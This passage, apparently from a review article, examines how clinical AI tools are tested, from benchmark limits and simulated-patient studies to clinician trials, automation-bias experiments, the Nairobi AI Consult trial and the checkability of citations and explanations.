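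A second problem is saturation, when so many models score near the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Scores on MedQA have reached 99%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The few remaining errors may be due as much to odd questions as to the models, and a hospital choosing between products that score 97% and 98% learns very little from the difference. Harder tests postpone the problem. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of more difficult conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score recorded by LLM Reference in the summer of 2026, at 33.1.

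Benchmark cases also tend to leave out irrelevant facts. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues measured the effect in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) by reanalysing a trial in which members of the public asked language models about medical scenarios. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete cases written by doctors, but 83% of the time when given single messages written by patients instead.

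Next, the researchers let the information come out over a conversation, as it does in a clinic, and accuracy fell again, from 83% to 64%. A patient may not mention a stiff neck unless somebody asks, and most benchmarks don't test whether the model would ask. The size of each fall depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes, and Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers may not apply in other settings. Newer models may lose less accuracy at this stage, since Microsoft's system gathered information well from simulated patients. Still, many developers don't test how well their models gather information. Nearly half of the roughly 500 studies in the review that Handler cites used exam-style questions, and very few measured whether the model recognised its own uncertainty.

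A model can get the right answer for reasons unrelated to the patient. Asadi and colleagues asked four leading models questions about images without supplying the images. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. Luck explains some of this, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, but it can't explain most of it. The answer can often be inferred from the question's wording, and some diagnoses are common enough to be good guesses.

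The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading image model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison was unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied thousands of similar questions beforehand. But the model had never seen an X-ray and could not read one, so a top score on this benchmark does not show that a model can read X-rays.

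Testers can look for shortcuts by changing the input and checking whether the score responds as it should. The score should collapse when they remove the image but stay the same when they reorder the answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes stress tests of this kind on leading models. The models could often guess the right answer with key inputs missing, yet very small changes to the prompt could confuse them. Bedi and colleagues' "none of the other answers" experiment is a similar test. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped markedly when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so testers who do this will underestimate how much the model can get from the text alone.

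Finally, an average can hide rare but severe errors. A score of 97.4% on 500 questions means 13 wrong answers, but the percentage doesn't show whether they concern a harmless rash or a missed case of meningitis. Vishwanath and colleagues found that the general and clinical groups did not differ significantly on MedQA as a whole, but the clinical tools did clearly worse on one category of question, which includes patient safety. Developers should therefore report results by type of case and by the harm each error could do. The checklist in the review of imaging models by Muneer and colleagues adds results for different groups of patients, tests on data from other hospitals and an analysis of the failures.

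### When a case needs several correct steps

Most benchmarks score one answer at a time, but a clinical case usually needs several things to go right. Suppose a tool has to find the relevant facts in a record, notice that a test is missing, interpret the result when it arrives, choose the diagnosis and pick a drug that is safe for the patient's kidneys. Suppose also that it gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

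0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 77% of cases have no mistakes. If each step were 90% accurate, the figure would be 59%.

Errors are often not independent, though. Some cases are hard at every step, perhaps because the patient has a rare disease or a confusing record. If all the errors fell on the same patients, 95% of cases would be fully correct and the other 5% would be wrong at every step. At the other extreme, if no patient ever had more than one error, only 75% would be fully correct. The actual figure is between 75% and 95%, and a developer can find it only by testing whole cases.

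Steps also affect one another. A tool that misses kidney disease in the record will probably choose the wrong dose later, even if it is good at dosing. But it might catch the mistake when a blood result doesn't fit, and the patient would still get the right treatment. The 95% may also be too high if it comes from tidy test questions.

### Choosing candidates or justifying use

In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify putting them into care. They point out that many systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. They want more prospective studies, which follow a tool's use as it happens, and policies that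 reward developers for doing them.

The second half of their evidence somewhat weakens their own proposal. If models with modest scores can help patients, a strict benchmark cut-off will exclude some useful models. Benchmarks are probably safer for ruling out models with specific, serious faults than for ranking the rest.

There is still a good case for broad, cheap testing. Wu and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses need clinical trials, but they note that trials are slow and expensive and can't cover every use of a general model. New models also come out faster than anyone could run trials on them. Trials can also miss rare errors. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000, a trial with 300 patients has about a 74% chance of missing it. A benchmark with 100,000 suitable cases would turn up about 100 examples, which no trial of ordinary size could do, but this works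 only if the cases resemble real ones and somebody checks how serious the errors are.

The two positions are partly compatible, because failing a benchmark can reveal a fault even though passing it can't establish that a tool is safe. They differ more on how far benchmarks can improve. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) think researchers can test whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. They propose that each benchmark come with explicit claims, which hospitals would check against their own records. If a test is supposed to measure diagnostic skill, for example, models that do well on it should also do well on a hospital's past cases.

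Raman and colleagues want the makers of each benchmark to publish a short card stating who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, and whether its answer counts as the final decision. A hospital could then compare each line with its own plans. Raman and colleagues admit that nobody has yet shown the cards would change what hospitals do, but the cards would take little effort to produce and would make a poor match easy to spot. Developers would then collect a sample of real questions and conversations and test the model again. This second test would have exposed about half of the fall in scores in the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed. The other half, from 64% to 34%, appeared only when real people used the models and made the final decisions.

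## Testing the tool with clinicians and patients

A benchmark score measures how a model performs on its own. In care, someone has to ask the question, read the answer and act on it. Developers have five main ways to test the model in use, and these differ greatly in what they can prove.

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|--|--|--|--|
| Simulated cases | The tool works through cases on a computer, and doctors may do the same cases for comparison | Whether the tool can reach the right diagnosis | Real patients, and usually doctors working with the tool |
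| Randomised vignette study | Chance decides who solves written cases with the tool and who without | Whether the tool changes people's decisions | Any effect on health |
| Shadow deployment | The tool runs on live cases, but the people giving care can't see its output | Accuracy on a hospital's own patients and records | How clinicians respond to the advice |
| Before-and-after rollout | A clinic compares its results before and after switching the tool on | Whether the tool fits into daily work | Whether the tool caused any change |
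| Randomised trial in live care | Chance decides which clinicians or patients get the tool | Whether the tool changes care and health | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Few tools get as far as the last row, as Lunde's search of authorised devices suggests.

### Simulated patients and MAI-DxO

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is software that runs on top of a language model. It starts with only the patient's main complaint, decides what to ask about the patient's history and then which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. Several AI agents have different roles: proposing diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging assumptions and weighing costs (Yildirim, *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*, 2026). Most earlier medical models received the whole case at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can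 diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, tested MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second group closer to what an emergency department usually sees. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of the complex cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the underlying model, and further tests with GPT-5.5 showed some improvement.

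Reference materials substantially improved the physicians' scores. In Microsoft's original 2025 preprint of the study, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, as every working doctor can. In the *Science* version, physicians scored about 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The critics were therefore right that the original comparison was unfair, but references closed only 14 points of a gap of about 61.

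The physicians still worked alone, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not include specialist teams. A generalist would normally refer these patients to specialists, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow against specialists. The emergency result is probably more useful to most hospitals, because more of their patients resemble those cases.

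Simulation makes some parts of medicine easier than they are in practice. The system receives physical examination findings as text, so it has to request the heart findings but not recognize a murmur by its sound. A simulated patient doesn't forget a medicine or refuse a scan. If the system orders a test that the real patient's doctors never ran, the simulation has to invent a result or give none. Journals also tend to publish cases because they are unusual and somebody solved them. A system that suspects rare diseases too readily could do well on such cases but order many needless tests for patients with ordinary complaints.

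In Microsoft's study, a version of MAI-DxO tuned to save money was 81% accurate on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated test costs of the systems it was compared with. These costs are based on benchmark prices, not hospital bills. Diagnosis is only part of care, and the study did not test whether patients would have received better treatment. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, accepts that the tool would need clinical testing before any use in practice.

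### When the public uses a model

A tool for patients has to work with people who don't know which of their symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this on 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Raman and colleagues later reanalysed the trial.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in one or two of them. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

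When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. They were much worse at judging how urgently the patient needed help, choosing the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. People using the models chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

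Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where correct answers were lost. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and by roughly another 34 points because participants left out of their final answer a correct suggestion that had appeared in the conversation.

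Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one reply recommended emergency care and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

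The second loss occurred when participants, who had no medical training, had to judge which of the model's suggestions were correct, the hardest part of the task. A typical conversation contained about two suggested conditions, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Real patients might do better than the participants, who were acting. Someone with an actual headache can describe it and has more reason to keep asking questions. The models were also old by the time the study came out. But when the researchers replaced the participants with language models that played patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted the human results. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated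 to how well people did with them. A company with a patient-facing tool therefore can't rely on simulated patients to find these failures, even though they are cheaper.

### Doctors with and without a language model

Early evidence showed little benefit from giving doctors a model, even though they know which symptoms matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Graders marked each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage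 points higher than the physicians without it.

The results were better for treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases with no single right answer. Those who could use GPT-4 scored higher. They also took longer and, again, did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone, according to the summary of these trials in *AI Consilium* (2026).

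A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the AI gives its opinion before the doctor has formed one or afterwards, as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was automatically better than the AI alone. A review by Wang and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one. The benefit varied a lot between studies, and there is a substantial risk that studies with poor results went unpublished.

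The trials show that a doctor with a good tool often fails to get its full benefit, perhaps by overruling correct answers or by asking too narrow a question. The software's design and the doctor's training may matter as much as the model. These results do not justify removing the doctor. Written cases suit a model very well because somebody else has already collected the facts and decided which were worth recording, but in a clinic the doctor has to do that.

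Doctors can remove some of a model's errors, as a study of Google's AMIE shows. AMIE is a language model system for medical consultations. An early study compared it with primary care doctors, using actors who described their symptoms over text chat. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a later randomised study, gave general cardiologists AMIE's help with difficult heart cases. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). One response described a particular abnormality on a heart scan that the scan report had not explicitly mentioned. The cardiologists usually noticed these errors and often called them mild. Cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments.

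The researchers think it is too early for AMIE to work without a doctor, and the error rate supports that view. At 6.5%, a cardiologist who consulted it about 15 patients a day would see roughly one such error daily. These errors were usually noticed in the study, but everyone there knew that the tool was on trial. A doctor at the end of a long clinic may be more likely to miss them.

### Planting wrong advice

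Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. The clearest numbers come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

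When the tool's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% even among the very experienced. All of them were looking at the mammograms themselves, so they had the information they needed to disagree with the tool.

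The experiment probably overstates the total damage in practice, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But doctors may trust a tool that is nearly always right more than they trusted this one, and could then be even less likely to catch its rare mistakes. The experiment also compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

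Language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first diagnosed a case alone and then saw a model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The physicians tended to rate these responses poorly, so they had some suspicion of a problem, but it didn't lead them to the right diagnosis. The odds ratio could be anywhere from 6 to more than 5,000, so only the direction of the result is very informative. Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised vignette study that systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

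*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a tool can make doctors more accurate overall while also biasing them towards its wrong advice. An average will hide this bias. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 75 of 100 cases correctly, and that a tool gives the right advice in 90 cases and the wrong advice in 10. With the tool, the doctors get 85 of the 90 right but only 2 of the 10, so their total rises from 75 to 87. But if they would have solved 7 of those 10 cases without help, the tool caused five misdiagnoses. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, which helps in deciding which cases the tool shouldn't be used for. They should also plant enough errors in the test to measure the difference, since a good tool won't produce many by itself.

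### Running the tool beside ordinary care

Shadow deployment tests a tool on real patients without letting it affect their care. A similar method is to run a model on past cases. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did this with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 76 emergency cases. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). With so few cases, the 67% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

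The test used real records, but the model worked from text alone. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and a patient's behavior. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, called the model "possibly ready for prime time" and said the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

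In a shadow run, the tool processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. This can reveal problems that don't show up in past records, before anybody relies on the tool. For example, a blood result may not have arrived when the tool runs, or a nurse may enter the key observation an hour late. However, if the tool flags a possible clot in the lung and the doctor never orders a scan, nobody may find out whether there was a clot. The hospital can reduce this problem by following patients for some weeks or by asking specialists to review cases where the tool and the doctor disagreed.

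Microsoft plans a similar study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently. In October the company's AI health lead expected testing to begin within a couple of months. The study should show how much accuracy the system loses with real patients instead of simulated ones, but it will not show what doctors do with its advice.

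Once a tool is in use, the easiest way to evaluate it is to compare the clinic's own figures from before and after its introduction. These comparisons are also the easiest to misread, because other things change over the same period. A clinic that introduces a tool at the start of the rainy season will see more malaria afterwards regardless of the tool's effect. Staff departures and new guidelines can also change the figures, and the people who chose the tool are often the ones who count the results, which may bias the count.

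The design can still give a useful warning. Yildirim cites a 2025 study of doctors who had relied on AI to spot possible cancer risks during colonoscopies. Without the AI, they performed worse than they had before they started using it. Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, though other things may have changed over the same period. Vignette studies and most trials are too short to detect this kind of effect.

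### The Nairobi trial

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record. As the officer types, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o without the patient's identity, then shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for something critical. The check runs automatically, and the officer can ignore the advice.

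Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, first compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. The study measured what clinicians did, so the next step was to find out whether patients recovered better.

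Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and 9,691 patients took part. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

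| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in feverish patients | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool. All three intervals include 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

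In the first row, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the rate was lower after adjusting for which clinic and clinical officer each patient saw. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 24 and 329. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw rates partly reflect that. The adjusted estimate is better, and shows about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

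The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. That was a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on the notes, especially at clinics that already audit their care.

When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents, not counting installing and supporting the software.

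The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The expert panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with a red alert. It rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, the usual fault was probably failing to act on it, which is the opposite of automation bias, where people trust a tool too much. A developer has to test for both problems because either can occur, depending on the setting.

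Some patients may still have benefited greatly. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told a reporter that AI Consult led her to refer an infant with a heart murmur to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). One such case among thousands of coughs and fevers barely changes the average, and a heart defect might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days.

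The trial has limits. Clinical officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could have picked up ideas from one another, which would make the groups look more alike. All the clinics were urban and private. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the design or analysis.

Agweyu and colleagues cite two more randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist and one of a primary care chatbot that a community helped to design. They also mention a small trial in Japan in which clinicians who used a language model to draft notes wrote better notes without losing accuracy. Improving notes is much easier than improving patients' health, and developers should not present the first as the second.

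### How many cases it takes to rule out a severe error

Developers sometimes report that a tool made no severe errors in testing. How reassuring this is depends almost entirely on the number of cases tested, as a short calculation called the rule of three shows.

Let p be the true chance of a severe error in any one case, and assume that errors are independent. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

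(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 300 cases finds no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a clinic that sees 100 patients a day would have about one severe error a day. If the test had found one severe error, the upper limit would be about 1.6%.

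| Cases with no severe error | Highest plausible error rate |
|--|--|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The same rule applies to the Nairobi result. Reviewers linked no serious events to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients analysed in that group, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, a network with 400,000 visits a year would have about 250 such events annually. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference does not prove the two kinds of care are equally safe.

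Even these limits are optimistic. The rule only works if someone would recognise a severe error when they saw it, and a missed cancer can look like a successful visit for months. The rule also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test, so three hundred adult cases without a severe error would be weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a children's hospital. And if the tool makes the same mistake whenever a certain drug appears in the notes, errors will come in clusters that can't be detected in a test without that drug.

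Showing that a tool *prevents* severe events takes far more patients, because researchers have to compare two low rates. Simulations based on the Nairobi data suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events as rare as deaths and hospital admissions. The trial's backers decided not to extend it.

### Whether trials can keep up with the models

The dates of the Nairobi trial lend some support to the objection that trials are too slow to keep up with language models. The clinics used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had released several stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate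 of what such tools can do.

But the trial itself was quick, enrolling its patients in 12 weeks and following each for two. Publication came more than 11 months after the last enrolment. The researchers spent some of that time judging events and analysing the data, but the journal took nearly six months to accept the paper. Researchers could shorten the wait considerably by posting results as soon as they have them. A clinic network with electronic records can also switch a tool on for some clinicians and off for others at little cost, which is most of what a trial of this kind needs.

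A newer model would not necessarily have changed the outcome much either. At least nine in ten of the responses with red alerts were already sound, but clinicians fully followed only one in five, so there was far more room to improve how often clinicians followed the advice than the advice itself. A better model might catch problems that GPT-4o missed altogether. Still, much of what the trial measured was how busy people respond to a coloured warning, and that changes much more slowly than the models do.

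Another reason to run trials is that the cheaper studies had suggested a larger benefit. From the earlier Penda study, a buyer could reasonably have expected patients to do noticeably better with AI Consult, but the trial found that any such effect was small. No benchmark, simulation or shadow run could have shown this, because none of them includes both the clinician's response and the patient's recovery.

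There is no good substitute for a randomised trial to show that a tool improves health, but a new version doesn't necessarily need its own trial. It would be sensible to run a trial of the tool as clinicians will use it, then repeat two cheaper tests each time the model changes. These are a shadow run on recent cases and a test of whether doctors still catch planted errors. A new trial would be worth the expense if those results changed, or if the hospital wanted to use the tool for different patients.

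Researchers also need to choose endpoints that the tool could plausibly affect. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still unclear what to measure when a general-purpose tool enters a field as broad as primary care. Most of their patients had infections or fevers, and about 98% avoided treatment failure with or without AI, which left very little for the tool to improve. A trial restricted to patients whom clinicians often misdiagnose would need fewer people and have a better chance of finding a benefit, but its result would apply only to such patients.

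## Making the tool's answers checkable

Clinical officers at Penda often ignored sound advice, and radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed bad advice. Both groups needed a better way to tell when the tool was right. Developers usually try to provide one by adding an explanation, but that word can mean at least six different things.

| Type | How the software produces it | What a clinician could check |
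|--|--|--|
| Image heatmap | Colours the parts of a scan that most affected the output | Whether those parts matter medically |
| List of influential inputs | Estimates how far each item in the record raised or lowered a prediction | Whether the items are correct and relevant |
| Cited sources | Retrieves documents, or generates references without looking them up | Whether each source exists and supports the claim |
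| Written rationale | Generates reasons for the answer in prose | The facts about the patient and the medical argument |
| Reasoning trace | Generates intermediate text before or alongside the answer | The same, plus any alternatives that the text raises and drops |
| Stated confidence | Generates a number, or calculates one from the model's probabilities for each possible answer | Very little in a single case |

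Ideally, an explanation would be faithful to what produced the answer, be quick for a busy clinician to verify, and lead to better decisions. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a doctor can confirm that a guideline supports an answer even if the guideline played no part in producing it.

### Heatmaps and lists of influential inputs

The best-known experiment on explanations predates the common use of language models in medicine. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants saw cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI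 and six with predictions from an AI model, and about half of them also saw heatmaps. In three of the six cases, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps. It highlights the bones, where low density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs.

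Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. That 2.2-point improvement from adding heatmaps to the biased models could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

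Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious and expected participants to notice them. The heatmaps probably showed accurately what the models were using, because the models did rely on signs of age. A clinician could also check a heatmap in seconds. But participants may not have known what to conclude from a coloured rib, or they may have assumed that the software had found something they couldn't see.

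Heatmaps don't add much to accurate models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

SHAP and LIME are two common methods for explaining predictions made from patients' records. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed by comparing predictions with and without it, across many combinations of the other inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Both give approximations. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods show which inputs mattered but not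 what the model had learned about them. Suppose a sepsis tool gives great weight to an order for a blood culture. The doctor can confirm that somebody placed the order, but the model may only have learned that doctors order cultures when they already suspect an infection.

A clinician can read a list of five inputs quickly, but may not read it critically. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of whether they do. The researchers shuffled the inputs and their weights to make false lists, then showed these to clinicians alongside the recommended dose without saying the lists were false.

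### Cited sources

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Software can check the first by looking up the source. This check is necessary because most of the DOIs (permanent article identifiers) that GPT-4o and GPT-5 generated for medical answers in *Med-V1* (2026) were invalid.

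It is harder to establish whether a tool's sources support its answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a 2025 audit called SourceCheckup found that between 50% and 90% of answers from seven language models were not fully supported by their own sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements lacked support. The same paper describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that retrieves documents and found that a model can cite a passage without having drawn the statement from it. Such a citation can still be useful if the passage supports the claim.

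Checking answers takes time, though. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent between 10 minutes and an hour per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers, whereas the median consultation in the Nairobi trial lasted 11 minutes.

Putting the evidence beside each claim could make the tool's answers easier to check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system on four American guidelines about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They told 14 models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim and tested them on 222 questions. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it fully supported the claim.

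Most of the models quoted accurately but didn't quote enough to support their claims fully. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Full support ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini. Among the stronger models, nearly all the claims that lacked full support were partly supported. For instance, an answer might recommend a statin and a repeat blood test within 12 weeks but include a quotation that mentions only the statin. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, full support for Claude Opus 5's claims rose to 85.1%. Developers could probably fix much of the problem by adding such a search, without waiting for a better model.

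Even a clear display of sources can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They then saw an answer from a tool called CORA with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences to save reading time. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the physicians' view of the citations strongly affected how they used the advice.

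| What the physician did | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|--|--|--|
| Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's correct one | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

A source can cover the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and physicians didn't reliably notice the difference. The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomise which answers had supportive citations, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may have come from harder questions. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the overall gain came from the sources.

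### Rationales and reasoning traces

A model's written rationale looks like a doctor's explanation of a decision, and its reasoning trace looks even more like a record of how the decision was made. Researchers test whether these reflect how the model reached its answer by changing the case and checking whether the answer changes.

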